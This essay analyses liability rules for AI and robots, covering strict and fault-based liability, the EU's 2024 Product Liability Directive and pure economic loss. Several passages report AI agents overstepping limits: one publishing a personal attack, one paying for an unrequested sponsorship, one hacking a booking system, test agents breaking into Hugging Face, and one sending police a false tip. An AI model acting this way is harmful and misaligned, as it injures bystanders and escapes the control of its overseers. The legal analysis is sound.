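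How much this matters depends on how dangerous the machine remains after the manufacturer has taken proper care. If €100 of care reduced the risk to one in 10,000, the expected harm would be €1, and the choice of rule would hardly affect sales.

The case for strict liability also depends on who gets hurt. Customers who know how likely a machine is to injure them will weigh that risk when deciding whether to buy, so a negligence rule need not lead to too many sales. Customers who underestimate the risk will still buy too many machines. The case for strict liability is strongest when the victims are bystanders, because they have no part in the purchase.

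Product liability requires a defect, so it can work like either strict or fault-based liability. The more safety a court says people are entitled to expect, the more of the remaining €100 of expected harm the manufacturer pays for. The 2024 Directive's effect on sales will therefore depend on how high judges set that standard.

A manufacturer's liability also does little to control how much people use a machine they have already bought. An owner who runs it every day pays the same purchase price as one who runs it once a month. Strict liability for operators would address this, at least for businesses, because each extra hour of use would add to the operator's expected costs.

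Victims influence accidents too. Shavell showed that no rule based only on the harm and on how careful each side was can lead both sides to choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is the better compromise where limiting the dangerous activity matters more than limiting the victims' activity. That clearly applies to the neighbour, since nobody would want to limit how much they use their own garden.

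American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) criticises the requirement that the activity be uncommon in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. If courts applied this requirement to delivery robots, operators could stop being strictly liable just as the robots became common and total accidents grew.

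### When the company cannot pay

Strict liability works less well if the company is too poor to compensate its victims. Suppose it can pay at most €4,000 per accident, however much it spends on care. The table shows what each choice would cost the company per machine.

| Spending on care | Company's cost under strict liability | Company's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €120 | €120 |
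| €100 | €140 | €100 |
| €180 | €200 | €180 |

Under strict liability, spending €100 on care would cut the company's expected payments from €120 to €40. That saves only €80, so the company spends nothing and the risk stays at 3 per cent. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so the same €100 saves the full €120 and the company takes care.

In this example, strict liability leads a company to take proper care only if it can pay more than €5,000 per accident. Under negligence, a company takes proper care if it can pay at least about €3,330. If it can pay only less than that, it would rather risk having to pay. Negligence therefore works better only for companies that can pay between about €3,330 and €5,000.

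Strict liability can also lose its advantage in controlling sales. The customer who values the machine at €150 above production cost would now buy it, because the company needs to add only €120 to its price. The machine would cause €300 of expected harm, for a net loss of €150. Under negligence the customer would also buy the machine, but its total cost beyond production would be €200 and the net loss €50.

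This matters for software because one fault can cause many accidents at once. A company with €40 million could pay for a single €10,000 injury, but if a faulty update caused 10,000 such injuries, the company would have only €4,000 for each.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of this field, describes one remedy for cases where a company cannot pay for the harm it causes: making a second, wealthier party liable if it can influence the company's behaviour. The 2024 Directive does this by making the manufacturer of a finished product pay for harm caused by a defect in a small supplier's software, which gives the manufacturer a reason to check the software before using it. Compulsory insurance can also help if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and charges careless companies more.

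Safety regulation is another option, because it does not depend on what the company can afford to pay after an accident. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, whether companies or the authorities know more about the risks, and what each system costs to run.

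### Care that a court cannot judge

If the €100 in the example pays for better training data, and a court cannot tell good data from poor, the court cannot make good data part of the care it requires. Under negligence, the company could then save the €100, leave the risk at 3 per cent and still owe nothing. Under strict liability, it would buy the better data because it would have to pay for the accidents that poor data caused.

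The same is true of any precaution that leaves little evidence. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A developer's equivalent might be how patiently its engineers investigate odd test results. A court applying strict liability needs to know only what harm the company caused, while a court applying negligence also needs to know what the company did and how much each precaution would have reduced the risk.

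The AI Act's data requirements for high-risk systems may eventually make data quality easier to judge, but courts will still have to decide how representative the data should have been.

Courts may also demand too much care. If a court wrongly required €180 of care in the example, the company would comply, because spending €100 and paying for the accidents would cost it €200. This would waste €30 per machine compared with the best choice. If the court required €250, the company would do better to ignore the standard, spend €100 and pay for the accidents. A moderate mistake can therefore distort the company's behaviour more than a large one. Companies that cannot predict what a court will require may also overspend on care to be safe.

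Product liability avoids these difficulties only where the neighbour can establish a defect without examining how the developer trained the machine.

Neither rule clearly leads to lower legal costs. Shavell expects more claims under strict liability, but each negligence claim should cost more because the parties have to argue about the defendant's conduct. AI probably widens the difference in cost per claim, since experts may have to examine how a developer trained and tested its system.

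### Whether lawsuits make products safer

The model shows how companies would behave if they responded to the threat of paying compensation. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) doubted that this threat does much to improve widely sold products. Customers avoid products with a bad reputation, regulators impose safety standards, and insurance covers many of the victims' losses. Legal expenses average more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

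They relied on studies of three American industries in which the number or cost of product liability claims had risen sharply.

| Product | Change in liability | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Industry's liability and defence costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Cars | Liability grew over the period studied, 1950 to 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
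| Childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | Lawsuits rose from about 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

Another study of small aircraft found that strict liability increased accidents because it reduced sales of new planes, so people kept flying older and more dangerous ones.

The car research also included five case studies, including one on the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode. In these cases, manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to damage to their reputations. None of the improvements required the threat of liability, though lawsuits may have led to some of them sooner, partly through bad publicity.

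These results are a reason not to assume that more liability always means more safety. But accident rates have many causes, and a modest improvement may not show up in a national trend. All three products were also heavily regulated, and aircraft buyers have strong reasons to find out about safety. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may matter more for other products, especially those that sell in small numbers.

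These results don't apply directly to software. A developer can change thousands of machines with one update, which may let it respond to lawsuits faster than an aircraft manufacturer. Many AI products also face lighter regulation than aircraft. Both differences suggest that liability could have more effect on software, but none of these studies tested that.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that the evidence was far too thin to justify abolishing a whole body of law. They also thought Polinsky and Shavell had left out the basic principle that a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its manufacturer accountable. Polinsky and Shavell had set fairness aside, as economists conventionally do in such analyses.

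The principle of accountability supports compensation for harm caused by a carelessly designed machine, and probably by a defective one. It gives less support for making companies pay for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented, because the victims of such accidents have not obviously been wronged. Advocates of this liability have to rely more on incentives, or on the argument that whoever profits from a risk should pay for the harm it causes.

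Goldberg and Zipursky also pointed out that Polinsky and Shavell's arguments applied to every kind of manufacturer's liability, including negligence. If customers and regulators already keep a product safe, there is little need for either rule. The dispute is therefore of limited help in choosing between strict and fault-based liability. One of the aircraft studies is more relevant because it compared accident rates before and after manufacturers became strictly liable, around 1970, but much else about flying changed over those four decades.

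Shavell's two positions are compatible because the scepticism about product liability concerns customers, who can buy from another company. Polinsky and Shavell thought the case for liability was stronger when companies injure strangers, such as people living near a chemical factory that explodes. The neighbour of a robot mower's owner is also a stranger to the manufacturer.

### Liability and innovation

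Companies often warn that strict liability would stop them from developing new products. It could also encourage research, since a safer design reduces the compensation a company expects to pay. In 1993, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found evidence of both effects among American manufacturers. Higher liability costs were associated with more product research when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high.

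Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that innovation in medical implants fell after lawsuits made it riskier for American companies to supply the plastics used in them. A supplier that earns little from a dangerous use has good reason to stop selling for it, which can leave manufacturers without materials.

Software has similar supply chains. A company that licenses a general-purpose model might refuse to license it for surgical robots if the fees were small and the possible claims large. Unlike a plastics supplier, though, a developer may be able to monitor and update its model after the sale. The 2024 Directive also reduces the risk for some suppliers by exempting non-commercial open-source software and letting manufacturers waive their claims against small software firms.

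Both studies measured how much liability companies faced, but neither tested whether the same amount would do more or less damage to innovation under a fault rule. They suggest that legislators should worry about very large or unpredictable claims, and about suppliers as well as manufacturers, whichever rule they choose.

A review published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, notes that a new product may be safer than the one it replaces but cause a new kind of accident. If courts are harder on unfamiliar risks than on familiar ones, companies will have less reason to introduce such a product. The hypothetical driving system that sometimes overlooked people carrying boxes could be treated more harshly for this reason.

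Strict liability for every accident would spare courts from judging the new design, but it creates its own distortion if the older technology remains under negligence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human drivers injure 2 people per million hours and are careless in 40 per cent of those cases, so they pay for 0.8 injuries. If an automated system injures only 1 person over the same hours but its operator is strictly liable, the operator pays for 1.0, and the safer technology has the higher liability cost. The distortion disappears if the same rule covers both technologies, as it largely does on German roads.

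### Arguments about autonomous systems

Under fault-based liability, a defendant generally has to pay only for foreseeable harm. Yao argues that AI agents make this requirement hard to apply, because neither the developer nor the user can predict each step an agent will take. Some scholars answer that it is enough to foresee the general kind of failure. For example, a developer knows that its model will make some false statements, even if it doesn't know which ones. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but thinks it does not settle how a court should divide the blame between the developer and the user.

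In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The person running the agent had reportedly given it broad freedom and had not read the post before publication. Under a fault rule, a court could ask whether a careful operator would have let the agent publish unsupervised, and whether a careful developer would have required confirmation first. A strict rule would avoid both questions, but the legislator would have to choose in advance who should pay.

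Yao would vary the liability rules according to how people work with AI. If a person controls each step, ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. If a person and an agent plan together, courts can borrow from the rules on contractors and professional advice, which look at who controlled the work and who relied on whom. If the agent departs from its task without checking with anyone, Yao favours treating it much like an employee or a defective product, for which a company can be liable even if it was not careless.

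Yao proposes holding developers to a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care. The agent should check its actions against its limits, disclose gaps in its knowledge, confirm important steps with the user and keep logs. Most of these precautions leave records, so courts could enforce them under a fault rule. Poor training data would still be hard to detect, so strict liability would remain the better way to discourage it.

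Whether liability is strict or fault-based, California's law AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding it simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The injured person still has to establish another legal basis for the claim.

*Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) argues that liability still had to give the people behind AI systems proper incentives because the systems were not yet fully autonomous. It examines which rule suits each party in the supply chain and warns that EU legislators might choose inefficient rules. AI agents have become much more independent since 2022, but companies still decide how to train them and where to use them.

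Developers, private owners and businesses that run robots make different decisions, which may call for different liability rules. The developer makes many choices that a court can't easily assess, which favours strict liability. A private owner's main duties, such as installing updates and following the instructions, are easier to check, so a fault rule may be enough. A business that runs a fleet of robots among the public also decides how many hours they work, and negligence rules control that kind of choice badly.

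Dickinson's argument for general tort law, by contrast, supports fault-based liability, since a negligence claim does not depend on whether an AI agent is a product or a high-risk system. But such a claim can succeed only where claimants can find out what the developer did.

### How people divide the blame

Under a fault rule, someone also has to decide how much blame each party deserves. American juries often assign blame in percentages, which can reduce what a victim receives. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people divide blame when AI is involved.

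The researchers recruited 199 people in the United States through an online research platform. Each participant read two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. After some training in what fault means in law, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

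In the first round, 36 per cent of participants whose answers passed the researchers' checks blamed the AI system in at least one case. They did so more often in the manuscript and lost-data cases, which the researchers had written so that the deploying company helped cause the harm.

The change in that blame in the second round depends on how one measures it. One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system.

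| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the company took over all the AI system's blame | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| If all three took over a proportionate share | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| What the participant chose | 25% | 30% | 45% |

This participant more than doubled the victim's share of the blame and reduced the company's. If the law reduced compensation by the victim's share, a victim who lost $100,000 would receive $75,000 instead of the $90,000 implied by the first line.

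Of the 97 answers that blamed the AI system, 73 per cent moved some of its blame to the victim or the user rather than giving it all to the company. That measure is appropriate only if the company should answer for everything its system does. Compared with a proportionate split of the blame, 26 of the 97 answers (27 per cent) moved extra blame to the victim or the user. Those 26 were about 7 per cent of all usable answers in the study.

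The researchers also tested whether people adjust their findings to help a victim once they know the financial consequences. In many American states, victims who bear half or more of the fault receive nothing. Participants who learned about a rule with such a threshold changed their answers from one side of it to the other in 10 of 258 cases. In a comparison group that learned only about rules without thresholds, 3 of 131 answers crossed the same thresholds. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent while giving almost the same explanation as before.

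Nguyen and colleagues conclude that companies and users who were careless with generative AI should each be liable for the victim's full compensation. If the user had no money, the victim could then recover the user's share from the company. This would not have helped in 23 of the answers, where the blame shifted only to the victim.

The study is limited evidence about real trials. Every participant had a university degree, worked alone and read a short text, whereas jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. The study also had no control group that divided the blame twice with the option to blame the AI system both times, so some of the changes may reflect second thoughts. Most European claims also go before judges, who have to give reasons.

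The experiment also did not test strict liability, because participants learned to assess fault. A strict rule would protect a victim who had done nothing wrong from losing money because of how a court divided the blame between the company and the user. It would not remove every dispute over shares of responsibility, since a victim's own carelessness can reduce compensation under the 2024 Directive too.

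## Which losses and which situations stay outside

A person cannot recover under either strict or fault-based liability if the law does not compensate their kind of loss. Article 6 of the European Union's 2024 Directive limits claims to three kinds of damage, and only natural persons can claim for their own losses.

| Damage to | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Death and injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health | Distress on its own |
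| Property | Private belongings, even if the owner also uses them for work | Property that the owner uses only for work; the defective product itself |
| Data | Destruction or corruption of private data | Data that the owner uses for work, even partly; data leaks |

According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), psychological harm must be a certified condition that affects the victim's general health and could require treatment. The preamble also includes the cost of restoring lost data in compensation, but someone with a free backup may have no financial loss to claim. Unlike the 1985 Directive, the new one sets no minimum for property damage.

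The Directive covers property used partly for work, but not data used partly for work. If a faulty program ruins a laptop that a photographer uses for both business and family life, the photographer can claim for the laptop, but not for any picture that also served the business. The preamble justifies excluding the data by the risk of litigation in "an excessive number of cases", but gives no estimate of that number.

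The Directive covers financial losses only if they result from one of the three kinds of damage. If the robot mower cuts the neighbour's foot and the neighbour cannot work for a month, the manufacturer must compensate the neighbour for the lost earnings. If the mower instead cuts a telephone company's cable and the neighbour, who works from home, loses a day's pay, the neighbour has no claim under the Directive. The lost pay is what lawyers call pure economic loss, because the mower did not harm the neighbour's body, belongings or data.

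English negligence law makes a similar distinction. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), careless contractors cut off a factory's electricity. The factory's owner recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but not the £1,767 profit on four more batches that could not be melted during the power cut. German law also restricts claims for pure economic loss, while French law has no general exclusion.

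According to the Directive's preamble, pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not create liability "by themselves", but they may lead to damage that the Directive covers. If a stranger tracked a child through an insecure smartwatch and the child developed a medically recognised anxiety disorder, the family could claim for the disorder, provided the court accepted the poor security as a defect.

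The Directive leaves other legal claims intact, including those based on contract, fault or data protection law. How useful they are depends on the kind of loss and on whether the victim had a contract with the company responsible.

### An agent that loses its user's money

The AI agent in Yao's example agreed to pay for a sponsorship its user had not requested. The Directive treats a company that sells such an agent under its own brand as a manufacturer, but it does not cover lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. In October 2026 the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their banking credentials will have to bear such losses themselves.

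The user's main claim is against the agent's provider, for breach of contract. The user must prove what the provider promised, that the agent fell short of it, and that this caused the loss. The provider's terms may limit its liability, though EU law protects consumers against unfair terms. A user who has no contract with the developer of the underlying model would normally have to prove that the developer was careless, and the claim might still fail in a country that restricts claims for pure economic loss.

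A European user could also ask their bank for the money back, because banks generally have to refund payments that the customer did not authorise. The bank could argue that the customer authorised the agent by giving it the password, or was grossly negligent in doing so.

Agents can also cause losses to strangers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That customer could ask the gym for a refund, but had no contract with the agent's user or developer. According to Gabison and Xian, a user may be liable under American law for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it.

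### A hiring system that rejects someone unlawfully

If a program rejects a job applicant because of age or ethnic origin, the applicant has a claim against the employer under equality law. EU rules already ease the burden of proof, because once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The applicant does not have to show that the employer intended to discriminate.

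Those first facts are hard to find because each applicant sees only one decision. Suppose a system considers 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 equally qualified applicants over 50. It invites 200 of the younger group to an interview but only 80 of the older group. This difference would be good evidence of age discrimination, but only the employer or its software supplier would have the figures.

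The applicant may also have a data protection claim against whoever decided how to use the personal data, usually the employer. The applicant must prove that a breach of the rules caused actual damage, which need not be financial. The employer can escape liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

The employer may blame the company that supplied the program, but the applicant has no contract with that company and will usually have to prove that it was careless. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made this easier to prove.

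### A faulty update that halts businesses

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Under the 2024 Directive, a court might well find such an update defective, and the supplier could not avoid liability by arguing that its program had worked properly when first sold. The businesses still could not claim, because only natural persons can, and most of their losses were lost trade, which the Directive does not cover.

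CrowdStrike's customers had contracts with the company. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million and sued in the US state of Georgia. CrowdStrike replied that the contract capped its liability at a few million dollars. Delta also alleged gross negligence, to which such caps often do not apply. In May 2025 a judge let that claim proceed, noting Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. Delta would still have to prove gross negligence to win on that claim.

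Businesses without a contract are in a weaker position. A café at an airport may lose a day's sales because the airlines have stopped flying. It could sue the software company only for carelessness, and in England or Germany the claim would probably fail because the loss is purely economic.

A patient who became sicker because defective software made a hospital postpone an operation would have a personal injury claim under the Directive, even if the software belonged to a business. The patient would have to show that the delay made the illness worse, but not that the software company was careless.

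### A model still under test

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how OpenAI agents under internal evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face in July 2026. A product claim over this kind of damage could also fail because, under the Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

Putting a product into service means first using it commercially "in the Union", so a developer could argue that an internal test does not count. If the test ran on computers in California, the developer could also argue that the first use took place outside the EU, even if the agent did its damage in Europe. A European whose family photographs the agent deleted might therefore have no product claim, although Article 6 covers private data.

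The remaining claim is against the developer for negligence. The victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care to contain or monitor the model, and that this failure caused the damage. There is little established practice against which to judge reasonable care. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful.

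Another law professor, Anat Lior, said that courts do not always need to look inside an AI system to find fault, since an automated car running a red light may be enough evidence. A victim could also argue that a properly contained agent should never have reached the victim's computers. Even then, compensation is uncertain if the agent copied files without damaging anything. The victim may spend a lot on finding out what happened, but some courts could treat that expense as pure economic loss.

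Victims also need to know whose agent was responsible. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and tried to fill in US visa applications. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that the company told the authorities only months later, apparently because it had just found the incidents in old logs. The White House then ordered the leading AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and help the affected organisations repair any damage, which may be quicker than a lawsuit for some victims.

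### The lawsuits and the proposals for new law

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by the end of September 2026, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He calls this a public nuisance, which roughly means an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles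 it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

These orders would not themselves compensate a company whose systems an agent had damaged, but the case could help victims indirectly. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. Evidence that the attack was foreseeable would help anyone who later sues for negligence.

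Some American writers want to go further. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would extend the American rule of strict liability for unusually dangerous activities to advanced AI, because developers cannot fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. The rule does not require a product, so it could apply to a model that is still being tested. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, would also change the law to make companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

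Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could hold back open-source AI. Kahn also warns that it might push AI companies to enter their customers' lines of business, since a developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes could decide to offer the service itself.

Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak and other members of the European Parliament want a liability act that would also cover models under test. Sam Altman's suggested liability framework might do so too, though few details are public. If liability depended on whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, it would not matter whether the company had started selling the model. In April 2026, however, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to shield the largest developers from liability for some disasters, including those causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed the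 bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

### Whether the law should cover these losses

The oldest argument against covering pure economic loss is that there might be no limit to the claims. In 1931 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". If CrowdStrike had to compensate the airport café, it might also have to compensate the café's baker and the baker's flour supplier.

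Businesses can also agree in advance on who should bear a loss. Gabison and Xian note that AI providers cannot anticipate every use of their systems and do not want to accept risks they cannot measure. Economic theory suggests letting the parties divide such risks by contract, once legislators and courts have made clear what rights each side starts with.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 900 shops and 100 factories use the same security program. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a faulty update will halt them all for a day, costing each shop €500 and each factory €100,000. The expected loss is €5 a year for a shop and €1,000 for a factory. If the supplier had to cover every loss and charged all customers equally, each would pay €104.50 a year for this protection. The shops would be paying mainly to protect the factories. A contract can instead offer the factories more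 cover at a higher price.

The supplier would also have trouble insuring itself, because every customer would claim on the same day. It would owe €10.45 million, a hundred times what it collects each year to cover the risk.

Some economic losses are another person's gain. When an update grounds one airline, some of its passengers fly with a competitor. In the Australian fitness class, the agent's user got the place that someone else lost. A company that had to pay for every such loss would pay for more harm than society as a whole had suffered.

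These arguments are persuasive for customers with bargaining power. They are weaker for a small shop that has to accept the supplier's standard terms, and they do not work for strangers. If somebody else's agent enters a company's systems, the company usually had no chance to agree on terms with the agent's developer. It may have insurance, but some insurers now exclude AI risks, and an insurer that pays can recover the money from the developer only if the law makes the developer liable. A developer that pays for none of the damage also has less reason to spend money on containing its agents.

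Endless claims are also less of a concern for break-ins. The victims are the organisations whose systems the agent entered, and they can document what they spent on investigation and repairs. A law could make developers pay these costs even if the model was still under test, and leave lost profits to contracts and insurance. This would fit the pattern Tran describes, in which private insurance works best when victims are easy to identify and their losses are easy to measure. An attack that shut down a power grid or a payment system would be much harder to insure, and Tran expects governments to have to step in.
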